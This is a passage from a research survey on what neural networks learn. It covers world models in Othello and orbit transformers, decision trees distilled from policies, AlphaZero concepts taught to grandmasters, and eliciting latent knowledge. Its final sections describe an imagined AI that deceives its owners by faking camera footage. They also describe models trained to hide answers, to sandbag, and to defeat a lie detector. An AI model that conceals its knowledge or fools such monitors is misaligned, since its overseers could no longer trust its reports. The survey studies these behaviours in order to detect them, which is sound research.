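The network seems to have used something coarser than the exact board. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and telling them apart does little to help a network that only predicts the next move. In all the networks Vafa and colleagues tested, predictions for different boards were more alike if the boards allowed the same moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

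A network can represent the whole board and still rely on other features when it learns a new task from few examples. A low score on the inductive bias probe reflects which features the network tends to use, so it is consistent with the experiments on Othello-GPT, in which a linear probe read the board from the activations almost perfectly and editing that representation changed the model's moves. Networks with better scores were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging whether black or white has more discs.

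The best-known part of the study concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses and predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the same orbits by a force that also accounts for much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given only as lists of coordinates at regular intervals. The model's predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

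Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had gone beyond predicting orbits, as Kepler could, and learned Newton's mechanics. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. They fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

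They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Even after training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Next, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In five different samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, all of them physically absurd. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true state.

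The odd formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. A search for a formula will return one even if the predictions follow no simple law, so the results don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the comparison model received the planet's mass, m₂, directly. The coordinates reveal little about m₂, since a planet much lighter than its sun moves in nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. This difference could explain part of the failure across many solar systems. It explains less convincingly the poor predictions in our own, where a planet's mass can be calculated from the known forces on it, and where the direction of the force depends only on positions.

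In 2024, Keyon Vafa and other colleagues found a similar gap in transformers they had trained on New York taxi routes. The models nearly always gave legal directions. But the street map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist, and the models performed badly when detours forced them off their usual path. That study tested a fixed model on the task it was trained for, whereas the inductive bias probe tests how a model learns new tasks.

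### Do the results conflict?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that do nearly as well as possible at every goal up to a certain length, so it doesn't apply to the orbit network, which takes no actions and has a single task. If anything, the two results are consistent. A network that learns one task well needs to acquire only what that task requires, as the calculation by Harwood and colleagues also suggests, and the orbit network seems to have acquired little more than that.

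The term "world model" also has different meanings across these studies. In the original theorem, the agent sees the state, so it never has to discover what the states are, and its model is a table of transition probabilities. Vafa and colleagues give the network a history of moves or positions and test whether it groups histories by their underlying state. The orbit network contains a world model in the sense that it can predict what comes next, but it seems to lack a compact explanation that carries over to other questions.

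A general agent might lack such an explanation too. Imagine a spacecraft that can reach any orbit we name, however many manoeuvres this takes. The theorem implies that we could work out from its choices where each engine burst is likely to take it from each position and speed. But a huge table of these outcomes would be enough for this, and nothing in it would have to correspond to a force or a mass. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions within the agent's environment, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent understands why they hold.

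It also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to choose its actions, as Richens and colleagues point out. For the robot at the door, somebody could work out the best choice for each k in advance and store the answers in a list: "more than" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and "at most" from k = 3 on. A robot that only looked up its answers in this list would pass the test, and we could infer the probability of 0.3 from its choices. But the number 0.3 wouldn't appear anywhere inside it, and no single state would cause all the answers. In Davies's terms, it would be like Network B, which had memorised its answers about landmarks one by one.

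Memorisation is much less plausible if the agent can handle every goal. The number of possible goals grows so fast with their length that a real network couldn't store an answer for each. It would have to compute its answers from something they have in common. But this argument depends on the size of the network and isn't part of the theorem. The proof uses only a small fraction of the possible goals, and for a simple environment the answers to those would fit in a list.

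The theorem can also be read as a description of the agent's beliefs. If the robot wrongly believed that the door opens half the time, it would switch near k = 5, and the algorithm would return about 0.5. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This could be useful for elicitation, since it would reveal mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones. But this reading assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it. Without this assumption, an early switch could just as well come from poor planning.

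Finding out whether a capable network computes with a model would require combining these methods. We could train a network to pursue many goals without giving it a model, infer the door's probability from its choices, and then search its activations for a state that represents this probability. If changing that state moved the switching point in every goal that involves the door, the estimate would be a common cause of the network's choices across those goals. None of these studies included such an experiment. It would also be difficult with current robots, because some of the vision-language-action models described earlier often ignore their instructions, which leaves them far short of the competence that the theorem requires.

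## Can people write down or learn what a policy knows?

A probe can show that Leela represents the third move of a winning line, but reading the probe's output doesn't make anyone better at chess. Researchers have tried to pass a policy's skill on to people by rewriting the policy as rules a person could follow. They have also looked for concepts in a policy's activations and taught those concepts to people through examples.

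### Rewriting a policy as rules

Such rules usually take the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the current situation that ends in an action. For a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, the first question might be whether the pole leans to the right, and the next whether it is already swinging back. The answers determine which way to push the cart.

A decision tree often balances the pole badly if you simply fit it with a standard algorithm to recordings of what the network does in many situations. A good network keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recordings contain hardly any steep angles. Sooner or later the tree makes a small mistake, and the pole then leans at an angle for which the tree had no examples.

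*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that fills this gap. VIPER first fits a tree to recordings of the network. Then it lets the tree control the cart and looks up what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the old ones, fits a new tree to all of them, and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree.

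VIPER also allows for the fact that some mistakes cost more than others. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated total reward from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and let V(s) be the same estimate for the action the network would choose. When VIPER fits a tree, it draws each recorded state with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions. This is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. Suppose that with the pole upright, the right push is worth 100 and the wrong one 98, while with the pole about to fall they are worth 90 and 10. The costs are 2 and 80, so VIPER draws the second state 40 times as often. A tree with a limited number of questions will then use most of them on steep angles.

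With this weighting, VIPER produced trees about a tenth the size of those from DAgger, the older method it builds on. Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes performed perfectly on the cart task, Atari Pong and a simplified Pong. A program can also check such trees. Bastani and colleagues used one to search for starting positions from which the tree would lose the simplified game. The program found one such position, and making the paddle slightly longer solved the problem.

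### How closely the rules match and how large they grow

In Pong, VIPER's tree received the positions of the ball and paddle, not the image on the screen. The choice of inputs strongly affects how closely a tree matches the network it copies. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that steer groups of five to seven simulated drones. Trees that received the same 14 numbers as the networks chose the same action only 78.2% of the time. The researchers then designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within radio range, and agreement rose to 97.9%. The closer match therefore depended on people already knowing which quantities were relevant.

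The trees were also very large, with about 1,800 questions per drone at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person can still follow a single decision, which takes at most 15 questions in the smaller tree, but could hardly keep the whole tree in mind. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) therefore use separate measures for single decisions and whole policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They rewrite each policy as plain Python code, then record how long it takes to compute one action and how many bytes the code fills. Trees compute actions quickly, but a small neural network can take up fewer bytes than a tree.

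Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees with 4 to 128 nodes, linear formulas and tiny networks. These nearly always matched the original's score on simple control tasks such as the cart. On average they fell well short of it on simulated robots and Atari games, but some fairly readable policies solved Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe. Larger trees might have done better but would have been harder to read.

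A tree can be large even when the skill is simple. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) shrink extracted trees by trying one simplification at a time and keeping it only if the tree passes a test that its play has not become worse. This makes a tree easier to read, but its actions may match the network's less often, because the test measures the score, not whether the actions match.

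A simple imitation of a network can match most of its actions and still score badly, or score well despite matching far fewer. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a simple formula for Ms. Pac-Man that matched the network's action 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree matched only 54.7% of the time but scored higher than the network. That tree may be useful for playing Road Runner, but it is a poor guide to what the network has learned.

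### State machines and logical rules

A decision tree that uses only the current input can't describe a policy that relies on memory. For example, a robot that patrols a corridor, turning round at each end, may see the same thing in both directions when it's in the middle, so it has to remember which way it was going. A finite-state machine can describe this policy with two states, "heading left" and "heading right", and a rule for switching between them when the robot reaches a wall.

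In 2018 Anurag Koul and colleagues extracted finite-state machines from networks with memory. They trained an extra component to compress the memory into a small set of codes and treated each code as a state. They then ran the policy and recorded which code and action followed each observation. Chraibi Kaadoud, Bennetot and colleagues (2022) instead built a machine from the moves of a program that was learning the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. They could tell when the program had stopped learning by comparing machines from different stages of training.

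Logical rules are often easier to read. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) define terms such as "carrying nothing" and "shelf to the north", and use them to describe every recorded state. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions. In a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves for delivery, one rule was that a robot carrying nothing goes forward if a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

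These rules are short, but they leave out most of the behaviour. By the end of training, they recommended the action that the robot took in almost 30% of cases, up from about 8% near the start. Rules for loading a shelf did much better than rules for moving, perhaps because a robot can reach the same place in many ways. The 30% may overstate how well the rules match the robot's behaviour, because the measure counts a case as a success if the robot's action is among those recommended. A set of rules that always recommended every action would score 100%, although the search for rules discourages such sets.

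Even if extracted rules predicted every output of a network, that wouldn't show that the network works by those rules. For example, the rule "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" predicts nearly all the answers of the small network that adds on circles. But someone who had only this rule wouldn't know about the circles, and couldn't predict which few sums the network gets wrong.

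To link rules to individual neurons, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, fit a separate decision tree to each neuron's response in a small network. Each path through a tree describes a situation in which the neuron responds in a certain way, such as when a walking robot is recovering from a slip. The link is only a correlation until someone changes the neuron's response and checks whether the robot still recovers.

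### From known chess concepts to new ones

Rule extraction requires a set of features to write the rules in, and for chess, finding those features is part of the goal. A decision tree that tested only which piece stands on which square would be enormous, and one that used human concepts such as king safety could miss whatever the network knows beyond those concepts.

AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Like Leela, whose design it inspired, it combines a network with search. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested with linear probes whether its network had acquired human chess concepts. They tried to predict labels, such as Stockfish's scores for material and king safety, from different layers of the network at different stages of training. The probes could recover many of these concepts, although AlphaZero had never learned from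 a human game. But a probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that people have already defined.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts without labels. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably require something AlphaZero learned late in training.

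For each position, they ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explains the choice, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. If the chosen line increases the concept, its activations should score higher along v than those of the rejected line after every move:

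v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t),

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after move t of the chosen and the rejected line. If AlphaZero is trying to *avoid* something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many directions may satisfy these conditions, so Schut and colleagues take the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to make most of the numbers zero, which is why the result is called a sparse vector.

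Suppose a layer has only three numbers. After the first move, the activation is (3, 1, 4) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 2) in the rejected one. After the second, it is (1, 2, 5) and (2, 1, 3). The differences are (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 2). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so we require the chosen line to score at least 1 point higher each time. The smallest solution is v = (0, 0, 0.5), since only the third number is higher in the chosen line after both moves. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 numbers, and they compare the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points.

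To check the method, the researchers applied a version of it to concepts that already had labels. The inequality held in 99% of new comparisons for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a set of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vectors for the strategic themes helped it solve the matching puzzles. This suggests that the network can use these vectors, but the tests covered only known concepts, not the new ones.

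### Which concepts are worth teaching?

The method produces a vector for almost any position, but many of these vectors reflect a familiar idea or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher on the vector than the rejected line after every move. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

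Any training on good moves might help, so the researchers trained another copy of the weaker network on random positions from AlphaZero's games. That copy improved much less on the prototypes. Training the weaker network on a small set of prototypes for 50 rounds brought it to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The figure depends heavily on the student, which had to be a version that agreed with AlphaZero's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It doesn't mean that 97.6% of what AlphaZero knows is impossible to teach.

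Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. From each set of activations they calculated a list of basic directions, and tested how well a mixture of these directions could reproduce each concept vector. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

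"Novel" here means only that a concept fits the positions in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter does not test what human players know. A grandmaster might know the concept but rarely get a position in which to use it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The players got no definitions, since the concepts have no names. In the first phase, each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its analysis. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

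| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Puzzles shown in all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 36 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 36 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 36 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 48 |

The numbers in brackets follow from the percentages and the design. Together, the four players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

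One puzzle from the first phase shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead. If Black drives it away by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

That difference determines whether a queen sacrifice works several moves later. White's queen takes a pawn in the centre, Black attacks the queen by moving a knight out of a bishop's way, and White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, in addition to the pawn. This is normally a bad trade, and it loses with the pawn on h7, but with the pawn on h6 Black's king is exposed and White is better.

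The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept in the first phase and two of four in the third. The solution to one of those two was a quiet bishop move that forces a rook onto a passive square before White starts an attack on the other side of the board. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with tactical threats. Any strong player would recognise that description, so if the grandmaster learned something new, it was probably when to apply the idea.

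### Did the players learn AlphaZero's concepts?

The players gave more of AlphaZero's answers after seeing its analysis, but the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Each phase had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so a few easy ones would be enough to produce most of the gains. The researchers don't describe a comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, which would have shown how much the difficulty changed.

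The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After a dozen examples, a grandmaster could notice that the answer is often a quiet or strange-looking move and start looking for one. The experiment with the weaker network controlled for this by training a copy on random positions, but the human study had no such control. A control group could study AlphaZero's analysis of positions that have no concept in common. If that group improved as much, the concept vectors would have added nothing to ordinary study of a strong program's games.

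Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct can understate what players learned. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a failure even if they had understood the idea. A different move may also be nearly as good. But some concepts didn't transfer. One grandmaster found the right pawn advance in the first phase, but in the third phase rejected another pawn move that, according to Schut and colleagues, applied the same concept. They suggest that people give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does.

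The study therefore gives good evidence that top players can get closer to AlphaZero's choices by studying its analysis, but much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts in the vectors. The teaching fits Ryle's remark that procedures can only be inculcated, because the players practised on examples, and neither they nor the researchers stated the concept in a form that a weaker player could apply.

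### What Go players learned from programs

Human players have also learned from programs without anyone extracting concepts for them. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players. Its 37th move in one of the games surprised Lee and the commentators. Strong programs soon became available to everyone, so professionals could check any move on a computer.

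Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied the effect in 2023, using more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong program to compare the player's chances of winning after that move with the chances after the program's own choice. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves tended to be better than before. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, who examined about 750,000 professional moves, found that the improvement was greatest early in the game and among younger players.

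These studies cover far more people and moves than the chess experiment, but nobody randomly assigned players to study with a program. The timing makes the programs a likely cause, especially since decades of earlier practice had not produced the same change. What the players learned from the programs is less clear. Go openings repeat often enough to be worth memorising, so a professional could play the first 30 moves much better by copying a program's sequences without understanding why they work. That player would resemble Network B, which had a separate entry for every sentence. Another player might have learned that a certain early invasion is stronger than people used to think, and could apply this in positions no program had shown them.

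A player who had only copied a program's moves and one who had learned when they work would both get better marks in these studies, because a program gave the marks. One could tell them apart by testing professionals in positions that differ slightly from a popular opening, where the memorised reply is a mistake. A player who had only copied the sequence would tend to play it anyway, while one who had learned when it works should notice the difference. The greater improvement in openings fits memorisation well, but it doesn't rule out understanding, since players have also had the most chances to compare their judgement with a program's in openings.

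## How can knowledge be recovered when a model's answers are wrong or withheld?

AlphaZero plays the strongest move it can find, so people can learn from its moves without worrying that it is withholding a better one. A language model's answers are a less reliable guide to the knowledge it contains. It may give a wrong answer because its developers trained it to, or because the mistake is common in its training text. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for knowledge that a model's answers omit or contradict.

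### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault using machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. A prediction network takes recent footage from a camera in the vault and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system compares the predictions for many series of actions and carries out the series whose predicted footage people would rate best. If some series of actions would let a robber take the diamond but leave the camera showing a fake one, the system may choose that series because the predicted footage looks perfect.

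To predict this footage correctly, the network must somehow represent that the camera no longer shows the room. People could avoid the bad plan if they had this information. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output to the network, called a reporter, which uses the network's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is to have people label scenarios they fully understand, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in scenarios they don't. Two very different reporters would fit these labels. The direct translator converts the network's own information into human terms. If the network keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude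 from the footage. People reach the right conclusion in the training scenarios, so the two reporters always agree there. They disagree only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the owners most need the truth. If the labels contain mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, thinks the main difficulty is learning how an AI's model of the world maps onto a human's. This is easy in the example because we decided that the network stores positions. With a real network, nobody knows in advance how it represents a diamond, or whether it represents one at all.

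ARC offered prizes for solutions, and one proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of scenarios with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to another difference between the scenarios, such as the position of a door behind the camera.

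Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the evaluator (a person or an automatic check) judges to be correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer may correctly label the ordinary programs used in training but miss subtle bugs in others. Her training labels therefore don't show whether a system has learned to predict bugs or to predict what she would say.

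The paper's title overstates its theorem, which covers only training that doesn't favour any of the systems that do equally well on the training feedback. In practice, training a neural network tends to favour some solutions over others, and the theorem doesn't show how often it would favour the simulator. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internals as well as its answers. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the difficulty that ARC considers central.

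### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels can teach a system to imitate its judges, one response is to do without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) uses the question "Are cats mammals?" as an example. We write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", run the language model on both texts and save an activation from each. A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Nobody tells the probe which text is true. Training adjusts it to minimise

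[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over many questions. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Giving both texts 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.25, and giving both 0.9 would produce a loss of 1.45. But a probe that gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 also has a loss of 0.05. CCS can sort statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so somebody has to decide this afterwards.

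A probe can get a loss of zero even more simply, by giving 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Across ten collections of questions and six language models, the resulting probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when a misleading prompt made a model answer wrongly.

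Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss without finding knowledge. For any property that a question either has or lacks, a probe achieves a perfect loss if it assigns probability 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. For example, if we add the word "banana" to a random half of the questions and "shed" to the rest, the probe can say "Yes" to every banana question and "No" to every shed question. It will be entirely consistent and confident without any information about the correct answers.

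This proof allows any probe, but CCS normally uses a linear one. A linear probe can't combine separate signals for the answer and the added word, for the same reason that linear probes failed on black and white discs in Othello-GPT. It can succeed only if the language model has already combined those signals, so the experiments matter more than the proof. When Farquhar and colleagues added random words, their probes often picked out the word instead of the answer. They also inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to find that opinion. Simpler methods that don't use consistency performed about as well as CCS, so its successes probably depended on truth being a prominent feature of the data, not on the logic of negation.

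*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix the method. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the answer each contains, but the next most prominent feature may still be something other than knowledge. Cluster-norm first sorts the activations into clusters, such as texts containing "banana" and texts containing "shed", and subtracts the averages within each cluster. This reduces interference from random words, but it can't separate what a model takes to be true from what it predicts people in general believe, which was the problem with the human simulator.

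### Models that err on cue

These disputes are hard to settle on an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain what knowledge it contains. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues therefore built "quirky" language models whose mistakes they controlled. They trained the models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. A model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property is called a model organism.

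Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts without Bob's name, using correct labels, and tested whether they still found the right answer when his name was in the prompt. The best method was an ordinary linear probe on pairs of texts like those in CCS, but with labels. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the models' truthful and untruthful contexts. For instance, if a model's own answers scored 0.95 without Bob and 0.15 with him, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score 0.86 on the Bob prompts. When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, the probe recovered 75%. The probes worked best in the middle layers, presumably because activations closer to the output reflect more of the answer the model is about to give.

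The test on harder questions imitates the situation of the vault's owners, who can label only the easy cases. The results suggest that a probe trained on easy labels needn't turn into a human simulator. But these models had just learned to give either the right answer or Bob's, depending on a name, so tracking both would be useful. A model that had absorbed a falsehood from its training text might have no separate representation of the truth. The probe may also have found what a reliable speaker would say in this prompt, which for these questions is the same as the truth.

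Mallen and colleagues also detected when a model was being untruthful, with an AUROC of 0.95, by flagging activations that looked unusual compared with those from truthful contexts. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a related strategy of finding the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera, then checking whether the same reason explains its appearance in a new case. This would not require translating the network's concepts into human ones. However, an alarm would show only that something unusual had happened, and many unusual events are harmless.

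### Recognising the answer among decoys

Police in some countries question suspects with a concealed information test. They list several possible murder weapons, for example, and look for a stronger bodily response to the real one, which only somebody involved should recognise. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted this test to multiple-choice questions.

The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, we take the activation at the last word of the correct option and subtract the average activation of the wrong ones. We average these differences over all the questions to get a direction w. For a new question, we compute x · w for each option's activation x and take the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises.

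For example, suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers and w = (1.5, 0.5). The four options of a new question have activations (1, 2), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), so their scores are 2.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 1. If the model answers with the second option, the method still identifies the third as the one the model recognises. The difference between those two options' scores, here 2, is a warning sign that the model may be concealing something.

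Dingeto prompted eight models from five families to answer wrongly. The method found the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. Balanced accuracy gives each answer position equal weight. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, the method scored between 0.28 and 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. It also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide an ability. It scored 0.93 on one that answers properly only after a password and 0.90 on one whose developers had disrupted its internal processing of certain topics.

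A probe can seem to detect hidden answers when it only reads what the model is about to say. If there are two options and the model is lying, the correct answer is always the other one. One two-option probe scored 0.985 in this way, but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The recognition method passed the same test. To check whether the model uses the direction, Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma-2-9B, the main model in the study, then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Erasing the direction didn't clearly show that the model needs it.

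The method might also help an inspector distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge by further training, called unlearning. After unlearning in Gemma-2-9B, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. In another run that targeted only cybersecurity, recognition in that field fell to 0.34. It also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry, so the training also did damage outside the field it targeted.

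Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs no separate honest model and no collection of labelled true statements. It does need some questions with known answers to find w, though ten were enough for an accuracy of 0.82. A version that found w without labels scored 0.81 on a general-knowledge test, compared with 0.83 with labels, although Dingeto still used labels to choose among candidate directions. The warning sign is less accurate than the recognition scores might suggest. In a model that Dingeto trained to underperform, it separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's outputs. Its advantage was larger when a model gave its wrong answer confidently. In one experiment, the output-based detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as confidence rose, while the internal detector's score stayed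 near 0.95.

Training can also defeat the method. Dingeto trained a model both to hide its answers and to make its recognition scores uninformative. Its recognition score fell to 0.34, close to the 0.31 for questions whose answers it did not know, although it could still answer 71% of questions correctly after its trigger. When hiding its answers, it was right only 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It must have identified the correct option to avoid it so reliably. A low recognition score can therefore mean that a model has learned to conceal its knowledge more thoroughly.

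The results come from one preprint by a single author. Dingeto trained several of the concealing models only once each, and the clearest result on unlearning rests on one run. Dingeto also retracts an earlier finding that a fixed direction could still be used to read the evasive model, because the first test fitted and evaluated the direction on the same questions. The evidence is good enough to show that these models often represent an answer they are told to hide, especially as it agrees with the results on quirky models. Certifying that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge would also require other groups to repeat the unlearning tests on other models.

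### Answers a model never gives

A model may also fail to express knowledge when nobody has trained or told it to hide anything. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues measured this in 2025 by scoring many candidate answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the fraction of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

Suppose a model is asked which river flows through Turin. The correct candidates are "Po" and "the River Po", and the incorrect ones are "Arno", "Tiber" and "Adige". Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. If the model's output probabilities rank "Po" above all three wrong answers but "the River Po" above only one, four pairs are ranked correctly, and the model's external knowledge is 4/6, or 0.67. The researchers also scored the candidates with a probe on the model's activations. If the probe ranks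 both correct answers above all the wrong ones, the model's internal knowledge is 1. The model has hidden knowledge if its internal score exceeds its external one.

In three openly available language models, the internal score was 40% higher on average. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers and picking the best will therefore sometimes fail, because the correct one is never sampled.

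Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have memorised that the Po flows through Turin. It could still have learned what a plausible answer looks like. Dingeto's tests on open questions give some idea of how much this matters. With an honest model, the recognition method picked the correct answer from the model's own samples 71% of the time, compared with 54% for a method that saw only the text. With a model trained to hide its answers, the figures were 74% and 68%, so most of what looked like recovered knowledge could be obtained from the wording of the candidates.

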